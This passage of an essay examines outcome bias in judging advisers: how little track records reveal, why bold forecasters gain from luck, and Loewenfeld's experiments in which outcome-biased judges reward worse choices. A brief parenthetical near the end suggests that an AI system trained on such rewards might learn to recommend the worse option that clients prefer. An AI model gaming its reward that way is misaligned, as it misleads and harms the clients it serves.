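Holmstrom also noted that an employer can save money by gathering further information only when the result is bad enough. Public inquiries usually work this way. Baron and Hershey remarked that governments seldom set up commissions to investigate policies that turn out well. The drawback is that inquiries rarely examine bad advice that had a lucky result.

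### How much a track record shows

Holmstrom's theorem shows that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. Holmstrom was clear that it does not show how much. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a result is worth when judging advice.

Suppose a good adviser is right 60% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time. A client starts out thinking their adviser is equally likely to be either. A success is 60/50 = 1.2 times as likely from a good adviser, so each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 1.2. Each failure multiplies them by 40/50 = 0.8. After one success, the odds are 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. After 12 successes and 8 failures, they are 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸, or about 1.5 to 1.

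| Track record | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One failure | 44% |
| One success | 55% |
| 7 successes in 10 | 65% |
| 12 successes in 20 | 60% |
| 90 successes in 150 | 95% |

A good adviser would average 12 successes in 20 cases, and a useless one would average 10. Both totals typically vary by about two either way, so the two advisers' records overlap heavily. A client who sees 12 successes therefore knows only slightly more than before about whether the adviser is good.

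A client who wants a test that passes only 5% of useless advisers but 80% of good ones needs roughly 150 independent cases. Over that many cases, a useless adviser averages 75 successes and a good one 90, each with a standard deviation of about 6, so a pass mark of around 86 roughly meets that standard. An adviser who makes ten major recommendations in a career would provide only a fifteenth of the cases needed.

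The number of cases needed may be larger, because the advisers a foundation would consider have usually passed some selection already. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes work by the organisation theorist James March on school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose chances of promotion or dismissal did not seem to vary between individuals. One explanation is that repeated selection leaves only skilled people, whose remaining differences are too small to show up in their careers. If the advisers are right 60% and 55% of the time, the same test needs about 600 cases.

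Some single results are much more informative. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit gave a 95% chance that he was in the compound. Imagine a president who thought it equally likely that such forecasts from this official came true 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. If the compound had been empty, the chance that the official was overconfident would have risen from 50% to 89%. Finding bin Laden there should have raised the chance that the official was reliable only to 61%. Holmström makes a similar point about extreme results, which can be overwhelming evidence if good work almost never produces them. (An evaluator who has many such forecasts can score them together, but most strategic advice does not come with a probability attached.)

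### Why strategy is harder than the arithmetic

The figure of 150 assumes that the cases are independent. An adviser who recommends twenty different investments because interest rates are about to fall has in effect made one prediction, and will probably be right or wrong about most of them together. Weaker links between cases also greatly reduce the amount of evidence. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.2, twenty results provide about as much evidence as four independent ones, and even a thousand provide slightly less than five would.

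Thousands of clients can consult the same AI adviser and pool their results, but this may only partly make up for the shortage of cases, because the model may rely on the same assumption about the economy in every answer and the clients will all live through the same recession. Pooling would help most when the advice covers unrelated questions, but that is also when success on one question is the weakest guide to success on another.

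One success can also make later ones more likely. Liu and Tsay allow that imitating the most successful people often makes sense, since they may be better on average as well as luckier, but this can stop being true when early luck brings further advantages. They cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. An adviser whose first recommendation happens to succeed may similarly attract richer clients and better information. The later successes are then partly a consequence of the first, and a client who counts them all as separate evidence will overestimate the adviser.

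Other people's actions make results even weaker evidence of an adviser's quality. Suppose half of all results depend entirely on what rivals, allies or regulators do, and are equally likely to be good or bad whatever the advice. Good advice then succeeds 55% of the time instead of 60%, while useless advice still succeeds 50% of the time. The test now needs about 620 cases instead of 150. Comparing the adviser with others in the same position could remove some of this noise, but a government deciding whether to go to war rarely has a comparable government to use.

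Collecting so many cases takes time, and conditions change meanwhile. A record built over twenty years of cheap credit may be a poor guide to advice given when credit is expensive. Discarding older cases makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer results to judge by, and there is no clear rule for how many to discard.

Advice can also change the event it predicts. If a general warns of an attack and the government reinforces the border, the enemy may call off the attack, and the general will appear to have raised a false alarm. A warning that a bank is about to fail can start the run that makes it fail. In the foundation's case, the favoured approach was more likely to succeed with $80 million than with an equal share of the money, while the other five may have stalled for lack of funds. Comparing the results of all six would make the advice look better than it was.

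### Would a sensible sceptic look biased?

If results can be good evidence, some subjects in the experiments may have been reasoning well. Suppose a subject reads about the heart operation and sees the stated death rate of 8%, but suspects that the story leaves something out. She gives a 10% chance that the physician overlooked a warning sign that put this patient's risk at 40%. If the patient dies, she should raise that 10% to about 36%. If he lives, she should lower it to about 7%. She would rate the physician's decision much lower after a death, and the experimenter would record an outcome bias, even though she had revised her estimate correctly.

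This objection is serious for the medical cases but weaker where participants can check the odds. In Baron and Hershey's experiment with two decks, participants were asked to imagine that they and the other student had both checked the ordinary deck. When the student drew from the ordinary deck first and the mystery deck second, five participants became more willing to let a winner choose for them again, and none became less willing. After two losses, two became more willing and eight became less willing.

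The version that began with the mystery deck is even better evidence, because readers favoured the winner even though the loser had made the better choice. A sceptic could suppose that the winner had a secret hunch about the deck, but that seems strained. The choices were also imaginary, so nobody lost money by judging badly.

*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) reports laboratory games played for real money. An "agent" could spend money to improve a "principal's" chance of winning a prize, and a random process then decided whether the principal won. The principal saw exactly how much effort the agent had made and could pay to punish the agent. Some principals learned the result before deciding on the punishment, and others only afterwards. Among those who learned it first, bad luck increased the punishment as much as a 1.4-standard-deviation drop in effort did. Principals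 who did not yet know the result responded twice as strongly to effort as those who did.

People with no stake in the prize, who had to give up some of their own money to punish an agent, reacted to bad luck as strongly as people with a stake, which suggests that the punishment did not simply express disappointment. Brownback and Kuhn also showed other people one round of an agent's play, including the effort and the luck, and rewarded them for accurately guessing the agent's average effort across all rounds. Bad luck lowered their guesses as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in observed effort did. Some of this effect could reflect careful reasoning, if guessers expected an unlucky agent to be punished and then try less hard in later rounds. But they saw how hard the agent had worked in the round they were shown, so doubts about that effort cannot explain the effect.

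Brownback and Kuhn favour mistaken beliefs about agents as an explanation, although the difference between 1.4 and 0.25 suggests that beliefs about an agent's general character are only part of the explanation. They also discuss a model by Gurdal and colleagues (2013), in which people who can see everything still respond as they would in more familiar situations, where effort is hidden and results help to reveal it. If this model is right, the bias comes from a habit that is sensible when effort is hidden but not when people can see it.

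These designs show that people use results even when the results are uninformative. They do not measure how far clients overreact when results are informative, as they usually are with strategic advice. Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013), in *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, therefore ask how to get evaluators to use the relevant information in an outcome without misusing the rest. Clients can check for overreaction by working backwards from their change of opinion. If the foundation's board went from 50% to 80% confidence in its AI system after one successful trial, it would have to believe that good advice was four times as likely to succeed as poor advice. With success rates of 45% for good advice and 30% for poor advice, it was one and a half times as likely.

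## Why does bold advice gain most from luck?

When clients read too much into results, the advisers who gain most are those who give bold advice, meaning advice that departs far from the usual expectation or stakes much on one prediction. An adviser who predicts a crash will usually be wrong, but will seem to have exceptional foresight if the crash comes. Clients give little credit for a correct prediction that next year will be much like this one.

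The foundation's AI system gave bold advice when it recommended putting $80 million into one approach. Suppose six foundations each put most of their money into a different one of the six approaches, and each approach independently has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. So at least one foundation's adviser will usually look brilliant, even though all six foundations should have spread their money.

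### Two forecasters with the same information

Suppose two forecasters must estimate the same quantity, such as how far next year's economic growth will be above or below normal. The true figure follows a standard normal distribution, so it averages 0 and lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to the true figure plus random noise that also follows a standard normal distribution.

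Because the truth and the noise vary equally, the best estimate of the truth is half the signal. The careful forecaster reports half the signal, and the bold one reports all of it. The careful forecaster's mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and truth) is 0.5, and the bold one's is 1.

Suppose the true figure is 2.5, an unusually high value. The bold forecaster predicts a figure above 2 whenever the noise is above −0.5, which happens about 69% of the time. The careful forecaster does so only when the signal is above 4, which requires noise above 1.5 and happens about 7% of the time. If there are equal numbers of bold and careful forecasters, about nine in ten of those who predicted the boom are bold, so a journalist looking for people who saw it coming will mostly find the worse forecasters.

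The bold forecasters really were closer on that occasion, with an expected squared error of 1 against 1.81 for the careful ones. But careful forecasters have the smaller expected error whenever the truth is within about 1.73 of zero, which is eleven times in twelve. Over 10,000 such questions, the true figure would exceed 2 about 228 times, and the two forecasters would have these records:

| | Careful | Bold |
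|---|---|---|
| Predictions above 2 | 23 | 786 |
| Of these, how many came true | 14 | 145 |
| Share that came true | 61% | 18% |

The bold forecaster caught 145 of the 228 booms and the careful one only 14, but more than four in five of the bold forecaster's calls were wrong. A judge who looks only at the booms misses those errors. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends starting from the predictions instead, by grouping forecasts with similar values and averaging the outcomes in each group.

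A deliberately absurd forecaster can outscore an ideal one if the judge looks only at extreme events. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an "extremist" who had the same information as an ideal forecaster but added 2.5 to every prediction. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, about ten times the ideal forecaster's 0.67. But on roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

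A bold forecaster may still be the right choice for some clients, because missing a disaster can do far more harm than a false alarm. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) discusses a dispute of this kind. In his work on "superforecasting", the psychologist Philip Tetlock tries to catch as many events as possible with few false alarms, while Nassim Taleb and his colleagues want warnings of systemic risks even if that means many false alarms.

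In the example, though, a fearful client doesn't need the bold forecaster, because the careful one predicts a figure above 1 in exactly the cases where the bold one predicts above 2. A client who acts whenever the careful forecast exceeds 1 will catch the same 145 events, with the same false alarms, and will have better forecasts the rest of the time. A client facing high stakes therefore has reason to act on a smaller chance, but little reason to hire someone who exaggerates. To do this, the client needs an adviser who gives a number instead of saying only that growth will "probably be normal."

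### The Wall Street Journal forecasters

The example simplifies an argument from Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), which uses a formal model to show that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict them. Those who overreact to a single signal predict them more often, and so are right about them more often. This may also explain why people associate successful new products with intuition. In *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, a summary of his research, Denrell remarks that intuitive methods are linked to correct predictions of hits because they tend to produce extreme predictions.

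Denrell and Fang then tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's surveys. In the laboratory, people whose wild predictions had come true were on average the worst predictors, according to Denrell's interview with the Harvard Business Review, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). In the survey data, the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

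In the last period of the data, Sung Won Sohn came closest to the actual outcome. He was one of the few who had predicted high inflation, and he credited an intuition from a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A contributor to Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, objected that the survey data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that much more recent figures were available. The criticism is fair because all the forecasters faced the same few surprises. The study therefore has far fewer independent observations than forecasts, and a period with more shocks might have favoured different people.

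The second objection concerns the measure of success. Denrell and Fang looked at cases where the outcome was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and counted how often each forecaster had also been more than 20% away from that average. This score had a correlation of 0.53 with a forecaster's average error. The blogger thought the correlation came from how they had built the measure, and he was partly right, because anyone who often strays far from the average will score more hits and also make larger errors. Even a forecast that greatly overshoots the outcome can count as a hit.

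But Denrell and Fang say that straying far from the average produces the hits, so the objection largely restates their explanation. The correlation is good evidence that a list of correct extreme calls is a bad way to find accurate forecasters, but weaker evidence that the people on the list understood the economy less well than their colleagues. In the example, both forecasters had the same information, and the bold one used it badly.

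Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions tell us nothing about the predictor's competence, which seems too strong. Forecasters who could see the true figure without any noise would all have predicted the boom. If they made up a third of the profession, with the rest split between careful and bold, they would account for 57% of the people who predicted it, and a correct bold call would be a fairly good sign of knowledge. If they were one forecaster in a hundred, they would account for only about 3%. How much a correct bold call tells us therefore depends on whether forecasters differ more in what they know or in how boldly they speak. For interest rates and inflation, they probably differ more in boldness.

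### The best record in a large field

Bold advisers also gain when clients compare results and pick the best. In 1991 James March published a model in which firms draw their performance from normal distributions with different averages and spreads. As Liu and Tsay explain, a high average matters less for finishing first as the number of competitors grows. In a very large field, the winner is likely to be the firm with the widest spread, whatever its average.

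Suppose steady advisers' results average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, while risk-takers' results average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If one of each competes, the steady adviser does better about 59% of the time. If a hundred of each compete, a risk-taker has the best result about 99% of the time. A risk-taker almost certainly has the worst result too, but few clients look for it.

In this example I have simply assumed that risk-takers do worse on average.

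Moselle and Zeckhauser looked at 2,462 firms over 24 years and found that the better ones had less variable performance. Weaker advisers may also take risks on purpose. *Competitive dynamics in forecasting*, a 2012 study of financial analysts, found that when markets became more volatile, low-skilled analysts moved further from the consensus than skilled ones did. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) uses a model to show that if advisers can choose how much risk to take, a client may do best to keep only those whose results are neither extremely good nor extremely bad.

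The best record can mislead even if nobody takes extra risks. Denrell and Liu, in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012), modelled careers in which success makes further success more likely, more so for some people than for others. The top performers tended to be the people whose early luck most increased their chances of later success, and they were less able on average than those just below them.

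A simplified example shows how this can happen. As before, good advisers succeed 60% of the time and useless ones 50% of the time, and a client initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to be either. Half of each kind work in a field where each of their ten recommendations succeeds or fails independently. The other half work in a field where the first result decides the other nine, because an adviser who starts well attracts clients who would have prospered anyway, and one who starts badly never recovers. The client sees the adviser's record but doesn't know which field it comes from.

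| Successes in ten | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|
| 7 | 65% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 55% |

A record of nine successes and one failure can only come from the first field, so it provides ten separate pieces of evidence. A perfect record almost certainly comes from the second field, where ten successes are no stronger evidence than one.

Real careers are less clear-cut, but the music charts described earlier fit the pattern. Liu and Tsay also cite a study in which the very highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. (Cognitive ability is only a rough measure of merit, of course.)

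If early success makes later success easy, recovering from a failure can be more impressive than succeeding twice. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example in which able people succeed at first 60% of the time and less able people 40% of the time. After a success, these chances rise to 70% and 59.5%, so a second success is weak evidence of ability. Somebody who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being able. If able people recover from a failure half the time and less able people only 5% of the time, somebody who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance of being able. If less able people recover 20% of the time, that chance falls to 63%, slightly below the 64% for two successes.

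Denrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on music downloads. Among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality than those that started out popular.

These results reverse when skill differs greatly between people or when luck has little chance to build up. If the client in the simplified version knew that each recommendation's outcome was independent of the others, ten successes would be the best record and would imply an 86% chance that the adviser was good. Denrell and Liu's result requires ability to vary less than the strength with which early luck affects later outcomes. Denrell contrasts trading shares with the Olympic 100 metres, which no unskilled runner will win by luck. Strategic advice seems much closer to trading, since it involves few independent cases and a successful adviser gets better clients.

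### The cases people hear about

Clients rarely see all of an adviser's results, or the results of all the advisers they might have hired. They hear about particular cases, and successes make better stories. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested how much a few selected successes can change people's minds. They asked online participants to bet on whether a college graduate's start-up or a dropout's was more likely to reach a value of $1 billion. Participants earned 50 cents and could win another dollar.

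Before betting, one group saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated, and another saw the same companies with founders who had dropped out. This was possible because some companies, such as Spotify, had one founder of each kind. Both groups read, and had to acknowledge, that plenty of successful companies had the other kind of founder. Even so, people who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout. Most participants reported medium to high confidence, and many explained in writing why their choice made sense.

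Both groups saw the same companies, so the companies can't explain the difference. Some of it could come from the introduction, which told each group that some people believed its kind of founder did better. Many participants may also have started without a firm opinion. But a client choosing an adviser for the first time often has no firm opinion either, and an adviser's brochure lists selected successes.

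Lifchits and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary population in which 17 people succeed, six of whom share some feature. An author picks five of the successes, four of whom have the feature, so the feature looks like a cause of success. In the whole population, however, people with the feature are more likely to fail. A book about companies that bet everything on one product could mislead its readers in the same way, even if every statement in it were true.

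People may also overrate what they learn from successful advisers. *Tips From the Top* describes a series of studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after receiving advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others, but the people who received it believed it had helped more. They knew nothing about how well their advisers had played, so this belief can't have come from the advisers' reputations. The best players had given more advice, and the recipients apparently took the amount as a sign of quality.

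### The preference for confident advisers

Good luck also makes people more confident. In experiments described by Chicago Booth, people tried to predict random events. The luckier ones tended to credit their own skill, made riskier bets afterwards, and believed they could tell others how to repeat their success. People who knew more about probability were more pessimistic overall, but luck influenced them just as much. A lucky adviser may therefore sound like an expert without intending to deceive.

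Confident advisers attract more clients. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore paid volunteers to guess people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, the volunteers could buy advice from one of four advisers after seeing how confident each one was. The more confident advisers sold more advice from the start, which encouraged advisers to sound even more certain. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

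Sah, Moore and MacCoun found in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013) that this preference depends on what clients can check. In their first study, people could see how accurate the advisers had been, and they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident but inaccurate. In the second study, information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money. Confident advisers were then more persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in buying information about these advisers' accuracy.

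The second study is closer to strategic advice, where a client may wait five years to learn whether an adviser was right. It also suggests that clients will make the least effort to check the advisers who most need checking. The first study is more encouraging, because it implies that people punish overconfidence if someone shows them the evidence.

Tetlock's long study of political experts suggests what clients lose by this. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many. The foxes were more accurate, but Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes them as much less sure of themselves and often happy to say "maybe". Lerch and colleagues suggest that media attention may favour less skilful forecasters for a similar reason.

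### Blame for bold advice that fails

Bold advisers may also suffer most from outcome bias. An adviser who departs from common practice and fails has nobody to share the blame with. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. Clients may dislike bold advice even before they know how it turned out, like the Americans who were much less satisfied with an adviser's $8,500 investment than with a $1,500 one. If the AI system's favoured approach had failed, the foundation's board would have lost $80 million on a single recommendation and would have been unlikely to forget it.

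However, Liu and De Rond (2016) report in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a review of management research, that people recognise bad luck when somebody fails but do not necessarily recognise good luck when somebody succeeds. They also point out that risky decisions which narrowly avoid disaster can pass for successes, as happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. An adviser who takes many risks then gets full credit for the successes, some credit for the near misses, and a partial excuse for the failures.

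Cautious advisers can also attract unfair blame when something extreme happens. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had tried them for failing to warn the public. The scientists were not cleared until 2015. Denrell gives the example of people who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. Their predictions were probably sensible given what they knew, but people remember them as foolish.

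Whether a forecaster benefits from being bold therefore depends largely on which cases people remember. In the example with two forecasters, the bold one made 786 predictions above 2, of which 145 came true and 641 did not. A client who remembers them all will think the forecaster is usually wrong. But if the client remembers every hit and only one in ten false alarms, they will recall 145 hits and about 64 false alarms, and will think the forecaster is right about 69% of the time. That is better than the careful forecaster's true figure of 61%.

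False alarms are probably easiest to forget when nobody acted on them. If an economist predicts a crash that never comes, most people lose nothing and have no reason to remember the prediction. But when a client follows a bold recommendation and it fails, the result is a cancelled product or a lost war. So luck probably helps the reputations of commentators more than those of advisers whose clients do what they say. Even when a client followed the advice, mainly that client remembers the failure. Other foundations considering the same AI system are more likely to hear about the treatment that worked than about the ones that didn't.

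## What do advisers do when they expect to be judged by results?

An adviser who hopes to be hired again has a reason to recommend whatever the client is likely to approve of afterwards. If the client judges by results, that may not be the advice that serves the client best. Loewenfeld (2024) showed in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* that even a client who knows all the odds can reward a choice that is worse for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. The problem is therefore not limited to advisers taking too much or too little risk.

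### A worse choice that usually looks better

His example has two lotteries, G (good) and B (bad), and three equally likely states of the world:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

G's best, middle and worst payoffs (11, 6 and 1) are each higher than B's (10, 5 and 0). Economists say that G "first-order stochastically dominates" B, which means that for any sum of money, G offers at least as good a chance of getting that much or more, and for some sums a better one. For instance, the chance of getting at least 6 is two in three with G and one in three with B. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose G.

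Yet B pays more than G in states 2 and 3. A client who judges only by which lottery would have paid more in the state that occurred will decide two times out of three that B was the right choice.

In Loewenfeld's model, a judge makes two comparisons between the lotteries: what each paid in the state that occurred, and what each was worth beforehand. The judge gives the first comparison a weight of λ, and rewards someone who chose G if

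λ × [u(G) − u(B) in the state that occurred] + (1 − λ) × [EU(G) − EU(B)] > 0

where u is the utility of a payoff and EU is the expected utility of a lottery. If the sum is negative, the judge rewards someone who chose B instead. An unbiased judge has a λ of 0, and a fully biased one has a λ of 1.

Suppose utility is simply money, so that G is worth 1 more than B beforehand. In states 2 and 3, G pays 4 less than B, and the sum is −4λ + (1 − λ), or 1 − 5λ. This is negative whenever λ is above 20%. In state 1, G pays 11 more and the judge always rewards it. So a judge with a λ above 20% rewards B two times out of three and G only one time out of three, even though the same judge would choose G for herself. (A λ of 20% gives the state that occurred a total weight of about 47%, because it already had a one-in-three chance.)

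If B instead pays 5, 0 and 10 in the three states, each payoff is as likely as before. But G now pays more than B in two of the three states, so the biased judge rewards G more often. The adviser's incentive therefore depends on which payoffs of B and G occur in the same state, even though the client receives only one of the two lotteries.

### What the judges rewarded

Loewenfeld tested the model in Toulouse with 282 participants, mostly students. Half were agents, who chose between lotteries like these, and half were judges, who received the payoffs. Each judge then gave a €10 bonus either to the agent who had chosen for them or to another agent picked at random. The judges could not keep the bonus and would not meet the agent again, so they had no financial reason to favour either agent. For each possible result, 73 judges decided separately who would get the bonus, while the other 68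 could consider only the agent's choice. When the judges chose for themselves at the end, they took the better lottery about 94% of the time.

There were four main pairs of lotteries. In the first, G paid €19.98, €10.76 or €1.54 in states 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and B paid €1.09, €19.53 or €10.31. Judges who could consider the result rewarded the choice of G 90% of the time in state 1 but only 24% in state 3. The table shows by how many percentage points choosing G over B changed an agent's chance of a bonus when B paid more in two of the three states.

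| Pair | G's extra payoff | Judges who considered only the choice | Judges who could consider the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.45 | +27.9 | −5.5 |
| 2 | €1.10 | +42.6 | +11.0 |
| 3 | €3.59 | +63.2 | +21.5 |
| 4 | €5.23 | +63.2 | +30.6 |

Results weakened agents' incentive to choose well in every pair, but reversed it only in the first, where choosing B cost the judge an average of 45 cents out of €10.76. So, as a group, these judges gave agents much less reason to make good choices, though they did not reward seriously bad ones.

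Loewenfeld estimated a λ of 59% when treating the judges as one representative judge. But the judges differed greatly, and many were close to one extreme or the other. If every judge is either fully biased or unbiased, about 66% are fully biased. The estimate rises to 80% in a model that allows one type to be more erratic than the other, which fits the data better. However, when Loewenfeld estimated λ for each judge separately, only 42% of judges had a λ above 90%, so the size of the fully biased group is quite uncertain.

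This mixture helps explain why the reversal was so small. Without random errors, an unbiased judge would always reward G and never B, while a fully biased judge would reward B only 33 percentage points more often than G. It would take three fully biased judges to offset one unbiased judge, so an adviser who didn't know which kind to expect would gain from recommending B only if more than three-quarters of judges were fully biased.

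### What the agents did

The agents expected the judges to be biased, and may have overestimated the bias. Their stated beliefs implied a λ of 79% for the representative judge, compared with the actual 59%, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the first pair, 42 of the 73 agents whose judges could consider the result thought B would give them a better chance of the bonus. They were right on average, but 26 of them chose G anyway.

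Across all the agents, the prospect of being judged by results made little difference to this choice. In the first pair, they chose G 71% of the time if their judge could consider the result and 75% if not, which is not a significant difference. The gap was significant only in the second pair (69% against 82%). In that pair, the judges rewarded G slightly more often than B, so agents who switched to B because they expected a biased judge hurt both the judge and themselves.

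Some agents may have felt obliged to do their best for the judge. Loewenfeld could not rule this out, but suspected that many had not thought about the bonus when they first chose. The agents spent about 15 seconds on that choice, no longer than agents whose judges couldn't consider the result. They then spent about 55 seconds stating what they expected the judge to do.

Once they had stated their beliefs, the more sophisticated agents tended to act on them. Loewenfeld measured sophistication with a test of seven questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. Among agents who expected B to be better rewarded, those who got every question wrong always chose G (3 choices), while those who got them all right chose it only 29% of the time (14 choices). These samples are small, but the share choosing G fell fairly steadily as scores rose, and economics students also followed their beliefs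 more often than other students did. First choices showed no such pattern.

Professional advisers have more than 15 seconds to think about what their clients will reward, and their income may depend on it. Loewenfeld expects outcome bias to do most harm when sophisticated agents serve unsophisticated clients, such as savers choosing a fund for their retirement. He also finds it hard to imagine that an expert who serves many one-time customers would fail to learn how to exploit their bias. (An AI system trained on such rewards might learn to recommend B without ever working out why clients prefer it.)

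The Toulouse judges had no reason to care about the incentives they created, since they never dealt with the same agent again. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, therefore planned a larger online experiment with 880 participants for March 2025. In half of the experiment, each agent faced the same judge repeatedly. The agent made 15 choices for each pair of lotteries and learned after each one whether the judge had awarded the bonus. Judges also saw a summary of the incentives they had created and could revise some of their decisions. If outcome bias is simply a mistake, the summary should have led them to correct it.

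The perverse incentives appeared again in an online experiment with a broad sample of Americans, both in single encounters and when judges could influence what their agents did next. The summary did not eliminate them, and agents responded to them, mainly those who scored well on the reasoning test. These results make the bias look harder to remove than the first experiment suggested. In Toulouse, judges who scored higher on the test or took longer to decide were less biased, which is consistent with the bias being a mistake. But some people may understand the incentives they create and still want to reward whoever brought them a good result.

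### The dike that nobody needed

Loewenfeld gives the example of a politician who must decide whether to build a dike. If no flood comes, a fully biased voter thinks the dike was a waste of money and re-elects the politician only if he didn't build it. If a flood comes, the voter re-elects him only if he did. Since floods are rare, the politician usually does better by not building, even if voters would have wanted the dike beforehand.

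Suppose the dike costs $10 million and would prevent $300 million of damage, and the chance of a flood before the next election is 5%. The dike is worth building because it saves an expected $15 million, $5 million more than it costs. If no flood comes, Loewenfeld's formula weighs the actual loss of $10 million against the expected gain of $5 million, and a voter turns against the builder if λ is above one third. Since there is a 95% chance of no flood, such a voter would usually reward a politician who didn't build the dike.

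With a 10% chance of a flood, the expected net benefit rises to $20 million, and only voters with a λ above two thirds would punish the builder. Partly biased voters would therefore discourage moderately worthwhile dikes, but not those with an overwhelming case. Fully biased voters would usually punish the builder of either kind of dike.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Loewenfeld cites their estimate that underinvestment in preparedness costs taxpayers about $4.07 billion in a typical year. Outcome bias could explain how people voted, but so could ignorance, because many voters who notice a relief cheque will never have heard of a flood defence that was built or cancelled. Loewenfeld's judges, by contrast, saw what the agent had chosen and what the alternative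 would have paid.

### Usually right, occasionally disastrous

In both the dike and lottery examples, the adviser's reward is fixed, whether it is another term in office or a €10 bonus. A fully biased judge then considers how often the adviser's choice beats the alternative but ignores by how much. The adviser therefore does best with advice that usually turns out slightly better, even if it occasionally turns out much worse.

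Suppose a strategy earns a client one percentage point more than the alternative in 19 years out of 20, and 40 points less in the other year. On average, it earns about one point a year less than the alternative. But it has a 60% chance of going ten years without a bad year, and an adviser who recommended it would then have beaten the alternative every year.

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) makes a related argument about agents who share in the gains, bear none of the losses, and are judged only on past performance. Their best policy is to hide the risk of rare, large losses and collect rewards until a disaster ends the arrangement. The harm in that model comes from hidden risk, but Loewenfeld's experiment suggests that disclosing the risk may not be enough, because his judges could see every possible payoff and its probability.

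The same judges usually punish a long shot. Suppose a safe policy is certain to be worth 10, while a bold one has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The bold policy is worth 20 on average, but four times out of five the client will see that the adviser turned down 10 and got nothing, and will punish the adviser if λ is above 50%. The foundation's AI system would have run the same risk if it had given good advice that had a 45% chance of success.

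Long shots can be bad for a typical adviser's career even though their rare successes can produce the most celebrated advisers. If a hundred advisers each recommend a long shot like this one, and the long shots are unrelated to each other, about eighty advisers will disappoint their clients, but the public will hear mainly about the other twenty.

The form of payment also affects which policy an adviser gains more by recommending. An adviser who receives a fixed bonus for beating the alternative has a 20% chance of earning it with the bold policy and an 80% chance with the safe one. An adviser who receives 5% of the client's gains earns 1 on average from the bold policy and 0.5 from the safe one. We might therefore expect advisers who depend on keeping one client to favour advice that is usually right, and those who sell books or forecasts to the public to favour long shots.

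Loewenfeld suggests that fear of outcome-biased judges might explain why companies are reluctant to fund risky research with high potential returns, and why some financial agents accept a small chance of a very large loss. Both suggestions are plausible, but his experiments did not test them. A manager might avoid risky research because he could lose his job if it fails, even if his board judged decisions perfectly.

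### Defensive advice

Advice is defensive when it protects the adviser at the client's expense. An adviser can do this by recommending something that fails mainly when the alternative fails too. Suppose the stock market rises 10% in seven years out of ten and falls 15% in the other three. A fund magnifies these movements by a fifth and charges a fee of one percentage point, so it gains 11% in the good years and loses 19% in the bad ones. It beats the market seven years out of ten, although its average return is lower (2.0% against 2.5%) and its losses are larger. When it loses money, everybody else does too, so the manager can blame the market. Loewenfeld mentions demand for funds that usually beat the market as a possible reason why assets that rise and fall with the market appear overpriced.

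The Heidelberg experiment in *Good decision vs. good results* suggested that following the client's instructions may not protect an unlucky adviser, but an adviser can also influence what the client finds out. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, agents controlled what the person judging them learned about luck, and they used this control to reduce their punishment. They exploited outcome bias more readily than most of Loewenfeld's agents did. That may be because withholding information is easier than working out which lottery a biased judge will reward, or because it does not require making a worse choice for the client. When the judges controlled the information instead, they did not avoid learning about luck, even though this information biased their judgment.

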